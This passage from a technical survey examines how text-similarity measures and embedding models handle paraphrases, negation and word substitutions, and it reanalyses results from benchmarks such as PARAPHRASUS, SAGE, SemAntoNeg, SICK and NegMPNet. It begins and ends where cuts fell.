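Several of the budget sentences are not exact paraphrases. "Last Monday" fixes the date more narrowly than "Monday", and the full rewriting leaves out the committee. In *Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level*, Kovatchev (2022) groups the changes found in paraphrases by type, including word form, vocabulary, syntax and discourse. He labels each change in a pair as preserving the sense or not, separately from whether the whole pair is a paraphrase. A pair that is not a paraphrase can therefore contain several changes that preserve the sense.

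Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, took 338 sentence pairs that people had rated 4 to 5 on the STS scale, where 5 means complete equivalence. A semantics expert and a student independently judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. After they discussed their disagreements, only 109 pairs (32%) counted as paraphrases. Both annotators rejected some pairs rated 5.0 and accepted some with lower ratings.

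The two annotators disagreed on 56 pairs, so they agreed on 83%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance.

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each annotator had accepted 32% of the pairs at random, they would have agreed on 0.32² + 0.68² = 56% of them. Correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.62, close to the published 0.63, which indicates moderate to good agreement. The annotators never settled 13 pairs, and Michail and colleagues labelled these as non-paraphrases because it is easier to argue that two sentences differ than to prove that they don't.

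Crowdworkers also rarely rate paraphrases as identical in meaning. Yamshchikov and colleagues used several paraphrase and rewriting collections, whose pairs received average ratings between 3.28 and 3.83 out of 5, except for restaurant reviews rewritten to reverse the opinion, which averaged 2.68. But random, unrelated pairs averaged about 2, so the raters seem to have avoided both ends of the scale. A rating of 3.6 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in meaning.

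Whether a small difference matters depends on the use. In fact checking, a reworded claim must keep its relation to the document that supports it, and *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* (2026) notes that changing a name, quantity, date or negation can break that relation.

### Where datasets and prompts draw the line

*PARAPHRASUS* combines ten datasets in three groups. In the first group, a model has to separate paraphrases from other pairs. The second contains only non-paraphrases, such as contradictory sentences, and the third contains only paraphrases. Reporting results separately for the last two groups exposes a model that nearly always gives the same answer.

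Michail and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, with three prompts that differed only in how they described a paraphrase. They also tested XLM-R, an older multilingual model they had trained on the high-overlap pairs in PAWS. The table gives error rates in percent. MRPC is an early collection of sentence pairs from the web, and "Near-identical" is the set of 338 pairs.

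| Method | MRPC | Near-identical | Only non-paraphrases | Only paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: "paraphrases" | 23.6 | 56.2 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3: "semantically equivalent" | 45.9 | 37.6 | 1.2 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3: "expressing the same content" | 37.5 | 41.7 | 1.6 | 36.4 |
| XLM-R trained on PAWS | 33.4 | 54.1 | 30.0 | 18.3 |

Llama accepted fewer pairs when the prompt said "semantically equivalent" than when it said "paraphrases". The stricter prompt did better on the near-identical pairs and the looser one did better on MRPC, which suggests that the MRPC annotators accepted looser paraphrases. The same model can therefore look better or worse depending on how strictly the test defines a paraphrase. Every method did worse on the near-identical pairs than answering "no" to all of them, which would give an error rate of 32%.

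The amount of replaced wording doesn't fully predict which pairs the model gets wrong. With all three prompts, Llama rejected "The girl was saddened by the disaster" as a paraphrase of "The disaster saddened the girl", and "looked the answer up" as a paraphrase of "looked up the answer", where only one word moved. This was a small model from 2024, so the results don't show that current models make the same mistakes.

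Datasets define sameness in more varied ways than embedding models seem to. In *From Semantics to Style*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) trained a small extra layer on top of a fixed embedding model, separately for each of 20 of their 21 datasets. One dataset covers conversational phrasing, and another covers whether two technical questions ask for the same help. Still, the layers trained on similarity and paraphrase data produced scores that correlated above 0.9 with one another. Because the embedding model stayed fixed, each layer could only reweight existing information, so full retraining might separate the definitions better.

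### Synonym swaps that change the meaning

Research on adversarial attacks shows that automatic synonym replacement often fails to produce paraphrases. These attacks replace words with supposed synonyms until a text classifier changes its answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examines two of them, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. In one example, a film review's "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

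The researchers asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They avoided asking how similar the texts were, because people may call two texts similar when only a few words differ. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the required 4. A grammar checker also found new errors in 38% of the altered texts.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's filters much stricter. A replacement word needed a cosine of at least 0.9 with the original word, and the altered text needed a sentence-embedding cosine of at least 0.98. Average ratings across three datasets rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18, but the attack's success rate fell from at least 85% to below 15% on all five datasets attacked. Much of its earlier success had come from texts whose meaning had changed.

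The same error would make a similarity test count a correct drop in score as a failure. The stricter filter doesn't fully solve the problem for such tests, because it keeps only edits that one sentence encoder already scores at 0.98 or above. A similar encoder would then pass partly because of how the researcher selected the edits.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the bad synonym swaps to words with several senses. In "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" for the intended sense of "recommend", but also "urge" and "advocate" for another sense. They checked 26,600 words that a WordNet-based attack had replaced in news texts. 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, and 75.4% belonged to a different sense.

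The usual filters caught few of these mistakes. Replacing words with antonyms lowered a sentence encoder's cosine similarity by about as much as replacing them with synonyms. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the grammar checker reported only 0.97 errors.

These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary paraphrase tests, because an attack searches for swaps that mislead a classifier and may favour bad ones. Chiang and Lee also used software to identify each word's sense, which adds errors. But the candidates from other methods were poor even before any selection. When the language model BERT generated 30 replacements for a hidden word, an average of only 0.08 were synonyms in the right sense.

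### SAGE and the order of long documents

*SAGE* extends the idea to 48,531 documents, each with a summary, from biomedical research, news and US legislation. Its three superficial edits put a quarter of the characters in capitals, delete every tenth character, or replace letters with digits, so that "committee" becomes "c0mm1tt33". Its meaning-changing edits shuffle the sentences, shuffle the words, or add or remove negations. The benchmark requires a measure to rate the superficial edit as most similar to the original, then the summary, then the meaning-changing edit, which gives three comparisons for each document.

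The Levenshtein ratio, which counts matching characters, scored highest at 0.333. The best embedding model, Google's gemini-embedding-001, scored 0.319, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored 0.011. *SAGE* interprets the top score as a 67% failure rate and as evidence that embedding models are too fragile for noisy text.

A simpler explanation is that one of the three required comparisons always succeeds for the Levenshtein ratio and the other two always fail. The ratio for two texts *x* and *y* is

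2 × matching characters / (length of *x* + length of *y*)

An average news article in the collection has 781 tokens, and its summary has 56. Even if every character of the summary matched, the ratio could reach only about 2 × 56 / (781 + 56) = 0.13. Corrupted copies of the article score far higher, so they always beat the summary. A copy with a few toggled negations scores close to 1, so it beats both. One success out of three gives 0.333.

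This calculation depends on how *SAGE* computes the score, which its main text and appendix describe differently. In the main text, the score is the share of documents for which all three comparisons succeed, while in the appendix it is the average of the three comparisons' success rates. Only the appendix's rule fits the result, because the Levenshtein ratio can almost never score a short summary above a nearly unchanged article.

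None of the 27 published scores (nine measures on three collections) exceeds 0.335. The scores therefore probably came mostly from ranking corrupted copies above summaries, and hardly at all from detecting changes of meaning. If so, the 0.011 for text-embedding-3-small mainly means that damaged spelling lowered the model's similarity scores for the copies below those for the summaries. That matters for noisy text but is weak evidence about paraphrase. The character-based measure's narrow lead over the best embedding model is no evidence that it tracks meaning better.

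The required order is also debatable. A biomedical article in the collection has about 203 sentences and its summary 14. A copy with one changed sentence shares all the others with the original, while the summary leaves out most of the content. A reader looking for copies of the article would rank the altered version first. Someone checking whether a document is faithful might rank the summary first, since one reversed finding can matter more than many omissions.

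Another task in *SAGE* suggests the opposite. Measures do better on it if their scores fall as text is removed, with a target similarity of 1 − *p*/(1 + *p*) after removing a share *p* of the document, or 0.53 after removing 90%. A summary preserves the main points better than an arbitrary cut does, so the formula doesn't transfer exactly, but it gives reason to doubt that a long document with one changed fact should score lower than a summary. The same doubt applies to a document with shuffled sentences, since every sentence remains intact. A fairer test would compare the scores of two copies of the document, one with a sentence changed in meaning and the other with that sentence only reworded.

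### Training on foils can push paraphrases apart

When a model ignores small changes of meaning, developers often try to fix it by training it on foils. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, found a side effect of this training in the image-caption model CLIP. They gave each of 56,191 images three captions: the original, a foil and a close paraphrase, which they call a hard positive. These are the scores for one image of brown grass.

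| Caption | CLIP | Trained on foils | Trained on foils and paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "blue grass" (foil) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" (paraphrase) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

Training on foils put the original above the foil, as intended, but moved the correct paraphrase to last place. An ordinary test with only the original and the foil would show an improvement.

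Kamath and colleagues therefore required both correct captions to score above the foil, as SugarCrepe++ does. People reached 99%, but model performance fell compared with earlier tests, by up to 38.7% for models trained on foils and by 12.9% or 14.9% for the original CLIP (the paper gives both figures). Part of each fall comes from the stricter rule, since random scores would succeed half the time with two captions and a third of the time with three. The larger falls in models trained on foils are the evidence of over-sensitivity.

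The training objective explains how this can happen. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains a text model on an anchor *a*, a paraphrase *p* and contradictory foils *f*. For one anchor, the quantity that training minimises is

loss = −log( e^s(a, p) / (e^s(a, p) + Σ e^s(a, f)) )

With a paraphrase at 0.80 and one foil at 0.90, the loss is 0.74. Lowering the foil to 0.50 reduces it to 0.55. The formula doesn't include a second paraphrase that changes a single word of the anchor, so that paraphrase's score could fall along with the foil's without increasing the loss. If the training paraphrases are loosely worded and the foils are close, a model can reduce the loss by giving lower scores to texts worded like the anchor, whatever they mean.

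Kamath and colleagues reduced the problem by training on foils and 591,753 close paraphrases together, which kept most of the gains on earlier tests. But training on paraphrases that reordered phrases helped with other reordered captions and not with synonyms, and vice versa.

Evidence from text is less clear. Michail and colleagues retrained XLM-R after replacing some of the foils in PAWS with random sentences, which are easy to tell apart from the anchor. The table shows how often the model rejected simple paraphrases from the AMR guidelines and how often it accepted pairs that people had rated 3 or lower on the STS scale.

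| Foils replaced | Paraphrases rejected | Different pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 46.6% |
| 25% | 32.0% | 42.6% |
| 50% | 14.5% | 58.9% |
| 75% | 5.3% | 85.3% |

With fewer foils, XLM-R rejected far fewer true paraphrases, as over-sensitivity would predict. But it also accepted far more pairs with different meanings, so removing foils mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. XLM-R reads both sentences together and outputs yes or no, so the result may not apply to embeddings.

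*Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) tests embeddings directly and reports that fine-tuning with foils raised the AUROC on negation to 0.980 but lowered the score for retrieving paraphrases of noun phrases from 0.704 to 0.656. This loss resembles the side effect found in CLIP, but it seems to come from fine-tuning itself, since fine-tuning without foils lowered the retrieval score just as much, to 0.655. The foils spread the embeddings much more evenly, cutting anisotropy from 0.166 to 0.012, but apparently made no difference to paraphrase retrieval.

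Fine-tuning an embedding model on negation data may harm its other uses, so *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* leaves the model unchanged and weights each coordinate of the embedding before computing the cosine. One setting controls the trade-off between sensitivity to negation and general meaning.

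## Negation tests

A negation test keeps nearly all of a sentence's wording and sometimes adds only one word, but the similarity score should usually fall. English has several ways to negate a sentence. These invented examples all start from "The nurse said that the patient was conscious".

| Edit | Result | Effect on the meaning | Jaccard with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" on the main verb | "The nurse did not say that the patient was conscious" | Leaves the patient's state open | 0.60 |
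| Negative prefix | "The nurse said that the patient was unconscious" | Reverses the nurse's report | 0.75 |
| "No" | "No nurse said that the patient was conscious" | Denies the report for every nurse | 0.88 |
| Negation of one clause | "The nurse said that the patient was not conscious" | Reverses the nurse's report | 0.88 |
| Double negation | "The nurse said that the patient was not unconscious" | Same as the anchor | 0.67 |

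"Without" works like "no" inside a phrase, as in "rain without thunder". Double negation is the only edit in the table that keeps the anchor's meaning, yet it shares fewer words with the anchor than three of the four edits that change the meaning. The prefix and the negated clause have the same meaning in different words, so a measure that reacts only to the word "not" will score them differently.

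Besides negating the verb, adding a negative prefix and using words like "no", *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reverses a sentence by replacing its main predicate with an opposite, so that a plane that "is flying" becomes one that "is grounded". GPT-3.5 wrote the edits from definitions of these four types, but its edits can mix them. The published prefix version of the plane sentence is "The non-flying plane is not in the clouds and blue sky", which also contains "not", so a drop in its score would be weak evidence of how a measure handles prefixes.

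### When "not" does not give the opposite

In logic, two sentences are contradictory if exactly one of them must be true, like "The door is locked" and "The door is not locked". They are contrary if they cannot both be true but can both be false, like "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold", since the soup may be lukewarm. Adding "not" to a simple sentence gives its contradictory, which is often much weaker than a contrary.

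The result also depends on scope, the part of the sentence that "not" applies to. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes a published tool that finds the main verb and adds or removes "not" by rule. One of the paper's examples changes "I'm very hungry" to "I'm not very hungry". Here "not" applies to "very hungry", so the speaker may still be a little hungry.

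Sentences with "and" need more care. Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, negated a claim that a form of cell death "could be induced via modulating rip1 and rip3", two proteins. They added "not" and also changed "and" to "or". If A means that modulating rip1 works and B that modulating rip3 works, the two possible denials are

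¬(A ∧ B) = ¬A ∨ ¬B  (at least one of them fails)

¬A ∧ ¬B  (both fail)

The published edit makes the second, stronger denial. If only one protein works, the original and edited sentences are both false, so they are contraries. The type of edit therefore doesn't determine whether it reverses a meaning, weakens it or leaves it unchanged, and each pair has to be checked separately.

### Tests from 2019 to 2022

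Blagec and colleagues trained six embedding models on 1.7 million biomedical articles and tested them on 100 sentence pairs that five experts had rated from 0 to 4. The best model's cosine similarities correlated with the ratings at 0.819, compared with 0.751 for Jaccard similarity. They also negated 13 of the sentences and replaced key words with antonyms in 7 others, then compared the average cosines for these edits with those for 11 pairs that the experts had rated 3.5 or higher.

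| Model | Rated highly similar | Negated | Antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent2vec | 0.706 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| Skip-thoughts | 0.899 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Paragraph Vector (PV-DM) | 0.652 | 0.930 | 0.968 |
| Paragraph Vector (PV-DBOW) | 0.568 | 0.936 | 0.960 |
| fastText (CBOW) | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.976 |
| fastText (skip-gram) | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.989 |

Every model scored the reversed sentences higher than the equivalent ones, but Frias later showed that this kind of unbalanced comparison can reverse the conclusion. One negated pair, "Rip1 was reported to interact with rip3" and its denial, has a Jaccard similarity of 0.88, while a published pair that the experts rated 4, taken from two different articles, has a similarity of 0.33. The result shows that shared wording outweighed the negation, but not how much the models reacted to "not".

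Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022), in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, tested far more models, 114 public sentence encoders, with a test suite called SemAntoNeg. They searched a paraphrase collection for sentences containing "not" and an adjective, looked up antonyms in WordNet and corrected the results by hand, which gave 3,152 items. Each item has an input and three options. For "I'm guilty", the options are "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". Only the last is a paraphrase, because it both adds "not" and replaces the adjective with its antonym. An encoder succeeded on an item if the paraphrase had the highest cosine similarity with the input. Guessing would succeed 33.3% of the time.

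| What the encoders' final training was for | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 1.9% | 81.2% |
| Paraphrase detection | 0.03% | 79.9% |
| Semantic textual similarity | 58.7% | 83.3% |
| Natural language inference | 66.6% | 93.6% |

The 1.9% accuracy is from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the most downloaded encoder in the library at the time. Accuracies fall this far below chance because the test is designed so that the correct option always has the least word overlap with the input. In the example, Jaccard similarity to the input is 0.67 for "I'm not guilty", 0.33 for "I'm innocent" and 0.25 for "I'm not innocent". A measure based only on word overlap would score close to zero.

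The same pattern makes high accuracies harder to interpret. A rule that always picks the option with the least overlap would score 100% without processing negation. No ordinary encoder follows that rule, but one trained on foils might partly learn to score close wording lower, as some image-caption models do. Items whose correct paraphrase keeps most of the input's words would distinguish this habit from processing negation. The best encoders here also did less well elsewhere. A large BERT model trained for NLI reached 87.4% on SemAntoNeg but 75.9% on the MRPC paraphrase collection, where the best paraphrase models exceed 90%.

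Some of the expected answers are debatable too. The suite treats "That is not bad" as a paraphrase of "That is good", but "good" and "bad" are contraries, and a mediocre film is neither. "I'm not innocent" is a safer paraphrase of "I'm guilty" because there is little middle ground between guilty and innocent.

All these encoders predate 2025, and newer results differ. In ALEE's 2026 test of 17 embedding models, negation was on average the easiest of four edits.

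### Why word contexts hide negation

The usual explanation starts from the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Models trained to predict words from their neighbours place words with similar neighbours close together. "Induces" and "inhibits" both appear between the names of proteins and processes, so the models place them close together even though they are opposites. "Not" appears in sentences on every subject, so it gives almost no information about the words around it.

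Adding up word vectors then makes the problem worse. Suppose an encoder represents a sentence of *n* words as the sum of *n* vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The cosines after one edit are

inserting a word: √(n / (n + 1))

replacing a word: (n − 1 + c) / n

where *c* is the cosine between the old word and the new one. For six words, inserting "not" gives 0.93. Replacing a word with an unrelated one (*c* = 0) gives 0.83, and replacing it with an antonym that has a cosine of 0.7 with the original gives 0.95. For 20 words, inserting "not" gives 0.98. Even an encoder that gave "not" as much weight as any other word would therefore move less for a negation than for many faithful rewordings.

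Modern encoders don't simply add word vectors, and the explanation fits them less well. The encoders that did best on SemAntoNeg also began as models trained on word contexts, but how an encoder handles "not" depends largely on the pairs in its later training. Later training on NLI data, which contains many contradictory pairs, was enough to raise BERT-based encoders above 80%.

### Training measures to react to negation

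Anschütz and colleagues used this approach to build NegBLEURT from the learned metric BLEURT, and NegMPNet from the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. They assembled 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them negations labelled 0 and half paraphrases labelled 1. They also included human ratings of machine translations so that the models would keep detecting other errors.

On DEMETR, a benchmark of deliberately damaged translations, the encoder's sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Its sensitivity to an unrelated translation was about 1 before and after training, so a negation now lowered the score by more than half as much as unrelated text did. Sensitivity to antonyms rose from 0.07 to 0.24. The model does not seem to have simply learned to penalise close wording, because misspellings and swapped words still barely affected the score. That was a possibility because most of the negated training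 pairs share much of their wording, since Anschütz and colleagues had discarded fact-checking pairs with a Jaccard similarity below 0.55.

Performance on other tasks fell. The average MTEB score fell only from 58.78 to 57.16, but the retrieval score fell from 43.10 to 36.12. Some of the largest losses were on ArguAna (46.52 to 19.51), where the task is to find counterarguments, and SciFact (65.57 to 30.83), where the relevant documents may refute a claim. A measure that gives a statement and its denial low similarity will naturally do worse on these tasks, but that can't be the whole cause, since the score for financial questions also fell, from 49.96 to 26.89.

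*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* trained the same encoder on more varied data. Each of 31,000 anchors has four negated versions as foils and two hedged versions, such as "I will probably go to school". Training pulls the hedged versions towards the anchor. They are closer to it in meaning than a denial is, though they aren't exact paraphrases. The paper illustrates the effect with the anchor "Global warming is real".

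| Compared sentence | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| Calls global warming a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Says the evidence is too thin to support the anchor's claim | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Says there is "no doubt" about the anchor's claim | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The last sentence contains "no" and strengthens the claim, so the trained model is responding to more than negative words here. The table below compares the original encoder, NegMPNet and the newly trained encoder, HedgeMPNet. NevIR is a search test in which each item has two queries with contrasting meanings and two documents, and a model has to rank the documents correctly for both queries. ExcluIR uses queries that exclude something. The middle two rows are correlations with assigned scores, multiplied by 100.

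| Test | Chance | Original | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 25 | 8.1 | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR | 50 | 69.3 | 46.8 | 73.1 |
| CANNOT (the data of Anschütz and colleagues) | 0 | 34.9 | 69.4 | 55.7 |
| M3-Counterfactual (biomedical claims) | 0 | 16.2 | 51.3 | 47.3 |
| General retrieval | – | 43.1 | 36.1 | 35.8 |

An encoder that prefers the same document for both queries in a NevIR item always gets one of them wrong, which explains why the original encoder scores so far below chance. NegMPNet's lead on CANNOT is unsurprising because it had trained on part of that data. Its training also made it worse than guessing on ExcluIR. HedgeMPNet does better on both search tests, but it still fails about 60% of the NevIR items and loses as much general retrieval ability as NegMPNet. With more training examples, its negation scores rose and its general ability fell.

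Li, Etoglu and colleagues (2026), in *MATCHA*, built a new metric for comparing generated text with a reference text. It starts from GPT-2's word embeddings, passes them through a few new layers and averages the results over the text. Training uses a reference *r*, a correct text *c* and an incorrect text *i*, and minimises

loss = max(0, 1 + s(r, i) − s(r, c))

The loss reaches zero only when the correct text scores a full point higher than the incorrect one, on a cosine scale from −1 to 1. The table gives average scores on SNLI, a set of NLI pairs whose incorrect texts contradict the reference, and on image captions, whose incorrect texts are unrelated to it.

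| Measure | SNLI: correct | SNLI: contradictory | Captions: correct | Captions: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| SimCSE | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| MATCHA | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

MATCHA separates correct from incorrect texts by a much wider margin than the other measures. The gap remains on TruthfulQA, a question-answering collection with no training data, where MATCHA's scores averaged 0.63 for correct answers and 0.16 for incorrect ones, against 0.69 and 0.56 for SimCSE. But these texts are not controlled edits. In SNLI, the correct texts share more words with the reference than the contradictory ones do (0.41 against 0.29 on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words), so counting shared words also separates them.

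In a second comparison in the paper, a text is classified as correct if it scores above the midpoint of the scale. BERTScore gets exactly 33.33 on all six collections, the result for a measure that labels every text correct when only half of them are. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, is then 2/3 for the correct texts and 0 for the incorrect ones, and the average is 1/3. BERTScore gets this result because its scores fall in a narrow, high range. The result doesn't measure how well BERTScore orders the texts.

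MATCHA's score also can't reflect what a negative word applies to. In the published equations, the new layers process each token separately before the averaging, so word order has no effect on the score. "The nurse did not say that the patient was conscious" would get the same score as "The nurse did say that the patient was not conscious." Training can still make the score sensitive to the presence of negative words.

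### Negation in the embedding and in the score

An encoder may fail a negation test because its embeddings contain no usable information about the negation, or because that information is present but barely affects the cosine similarity. Two 2026 studies examined this in models that match text with images or sounds. Their evidence applies only indirectly to comparisons between texts, but both studies also analysed the text embeddings.

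Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, tested CLIP on photographs with labelled objects. For queries like "a dog", CLIP scored images containing the object above the others with an AUROC of 0.88. Queries like "no dog" should reverse the order, but the rankings for the plain and negated queries had a Spearman correlation of 0.94, and images without the object outscored images with it only 11.2% of the time. Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to handle negation or word order scored between 9.3% and 19.0% on this measure, all below chance.

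The text embeddings did contain a signal of negation. Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many objects. The differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. Ranking images by this shared direction alone tended to place those without the object above those with it, with an AUROC of 0.70.

To find out why the signal had no effect, they split the embedding **t** of a negated query into two components, one parallel to the embedding of the plain query and one perpendicular to it. The score with an image embedding **v** then splits into two parts, one from each component.

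**v** · **t** = **v** · **t**(plain part) + **v** · **t**(remainder)

In an invented example for the query "no dog", the plain part contributes 0.27 for an image with a dog and 0.18 for one without, while the remainder contributes −0.01 and 0.02. The totals are 0.26 and 0.20, so the image with the dog ranks first even though the remainder is higher for the image without one. Multiplying the remainder by 5 changes the totals to 0.22 and 0.28, which reverses the order. When Alshehri and colleagues amplified the real remainder, accuracy on negated queries rose from 12% to 66%. Amplifying it didn't help with queries such as "neither umbrella nor person", where the remainder was higher for the wrong images.

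Their own solution estimates the probability *p* that the object is present, without changing the embeddings, and scores "no X" as 1 − *p*. It reaches 88.7%. This reverses the order CLIP gives for the plain query, so it works as well as CLIP detects the object. It requires software to identify which words in a query are negated.

Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, reached a less favourable conclusion about the embeddings of audio-text models. They compared a query of the form "P, with no Y", where P names two sounds and Y a third, with several variants. The variants include the affirmative "P, with Y", a paraphrase that reorders the sounds and replaces "no" with "without", a version with one sound replaced, and versions that move the negation to another sound. Their main figure places the affirmative on a scale from 0 (an unrelated query) to 1 (the paraphrase).

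(s(q, affirmative) − s(q, unrelated)) / (s(q, paraphrase) − s(q, unrelated))

| Comparison | CLAP (average of five versions) | WAVE-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, on the 0–1 scale | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Distance moved by negation, as a share of the distance moved by replacing a sound | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Cosine between queries that negate different sounds | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Cosine after replacing one sound | 0.58 | 0.70 |

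The affirmative query, which means the opposite, was slightly closer to the original query than the paraphrase was. Word overlap may again explain this, since the affirmative differs from the original by one word and the paraphrase by more. The scope result is harder to explain by shared topic. Moving the negation from one sound to another reverses two facts about the recording, yet it changed the embedding less than replacing a single sound did.

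Kuan and Lee then built 1,000 pairs of recordings that differed only in whether they contained Y or another sound of similar type and loudness. A model that handled "no Y" correctly would score the recording without Y higher. CLAP still scored the one with Y higher, by an average of 0.018, compared with 0.072 for the affirmative query. Adding "no" therefore reduced the gap by three quarters. For WAVE-7B, it reduced the gap by only about a quarter, from 0.022 to 0.016.

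Kuan and Lee conclude that these models under-encode negation. They didn't look for a common negation direction, so the signal could instead be present but too weak to change the ranking, as in CLIP. Subtracting a fifth of the negated sound's embedding from the query raised WAVE-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 43.5% to 54.5% on one collection, but hardly improved retrieval from the whole collection. For text, the semantic adapter also suggests that the signal is present, as the CLIP study did, since reweighting a fixed embedding can only bring out information it already holds.

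### Should a negated sentence score low?

All these tests assume that a sentence and its negation should score low, or at least lower than a paraphrase. SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs, allows this assumption to be checked against human judgment. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, had ten people rate each pair from 1 to 5 for how related the two meanings were. People also gave each pair an NLI label. "Contradiction" here means that one sentence is false whenever the other is true, so it includes contraries. The table shows the distribution of average ratings.

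| Average rating | Entailment (2,821 pairs) | Contradiction (1,424 pairs) | Neutral (5,595 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 2–3 | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| 3–4 | 5% | 70% | 49% |
| 4–5 | 95% | 22% | 12% |

No contradictory pair averaged below 2, and 92% averaged 3 or more. "The young boys are playing outdoors and the man is smiling nearby" received 3.6 when paired with a sentence saying that no boy is playing outdoors and no man is smiling. Most of these contradictions are negations, since negative words alone identify 86.4% of them.

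The raters were judging relatedness, and a sentence and its denial are related. Raters following any of three similarity guides would also have to score such a pair above 0. Blagec and colleagues' experts gave 0 for "no relation" and 2 for sentences that are not equivalent but share some details. The guide for a related task, SemEval's *Task Description* for cross-level similarity, reserves 0 for items that differ in both meaning and topic. The STS scale gives 0 to completely dissimilar sentences and 1 to sentences that are not equivalent but share a topic. Beyond that, STS ratings are of limited help because negation is rare in those collections, as Marelli and colleagues note.

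A test that counts any high score as a failure would therefore fail human raters too. If a negated sentence had to score below 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, which corresponds to 2.2 on SICK's scale, at least 92% of the contradictory pairs would break the rule. It is much safer to test whether entailed pairs score higher than contradictory ones. The SICK ratings would pass that test in about three quarters of comparisons, even if the contradictory pair were rated higher whenever the two ratings fell in the same band.

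The ratings also give a rough idea of how far the score should fall. Using the middle of each rating band, we get an average of about 3.6 for contradictory pairs. If identical sentences rate 5 and unrelated ones 1, people's margin is about 0.34. In the test by Nikiema and colleagues, all-mpnet-base-v2 had a margin of 0.12 for negation. The two sets of sentences differ, but the comparison suggests that this encoder reacts too little to negation, even by the standard of relatedness.

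Designers of negation data have instead chosen their own targets, which don't agree with one another or with SICK.

| Collection | Target for a sentence and its negation | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| SICK | About 3.6 (average human rating of contradictory pairs) | 1 to 5 |
| CANNOT | 0 | 0 to 1, where 1 is a paraphrase |
| M3-Counterfactual | −1 | 0 for "there is no evidence that…", 1 for a hedged version |

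Training a measure for one target can reduce its agreement with another. After training on CANNOT, NegMPNet's correlation with SICK's ratings fell from 80.59 to 76.71, while its correlation with the STS benchmark rose slightly, from 83.42 to 84.18. The fall on SICK is consistent with the model now scoring denials lower than people do. It doesn't prove this, because the correlation with the biomedical ratings also fell, from 80.43 to 64.45, and that collection contains almost no contradictions.

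Low target scores do suit some uses. When Li and colleagues had three people grade answers against the reference "Growth is not affected by caffeine consumption", the answer that coffee will stunt growth received the worst of five grades. Graders who care whether an answer is true can consider a denial of the reference worse than an unrelated sentence.

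## Word substitution and role-swap tests

Negating a sentence usually adds a word. Replacing a word lets a researcher test other changes in meaning, such as a different amount, name or duty. These invented edits all start from the sentence "The garage in Leeds must sell the cheap car within 30 days".

| Replacement | Change | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | cheap → inexpensive | Almost none |
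| Antonym | cheap → expensive | Describes the opposite kind of car |
| More general term | car → vehicle | Loses a detail |
| More specific term | car → hatchback | Adds a detail |
| Number | 30 → 90 | Gives the garage longer |
| Name | Leeds → York | Refers to another garage |
| Modal verb | must → may | Turns a duty into a permission |

Replacing a word with a more general one can weaken or strengthen a sentence. "A dog is in the garden" entails "An animal is in the garden", so the swap weakens it. Changing "No dogs are allowed" to "No animals are allowed" strengthens it, because the second sentence entails the first but not the reverse. A rule that swaps in general terms can therefore have either effect, so each pair it produces needs its own check.

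### Two words in the same slot

If an anchor has *n* distinct words and the edit replaces one that occurs only once with a word that is new to the sentence, the Jaccard similarity is

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

The garage sentence has 11 distinct words, so all seven edits score 10/12, or 0.83, on overlap. Overlap therefore can't explain why a measure scores the synonym and antonym versions differently. In the additive model, the gap between those two scores is an estimate of *d*, the effect of meaning.

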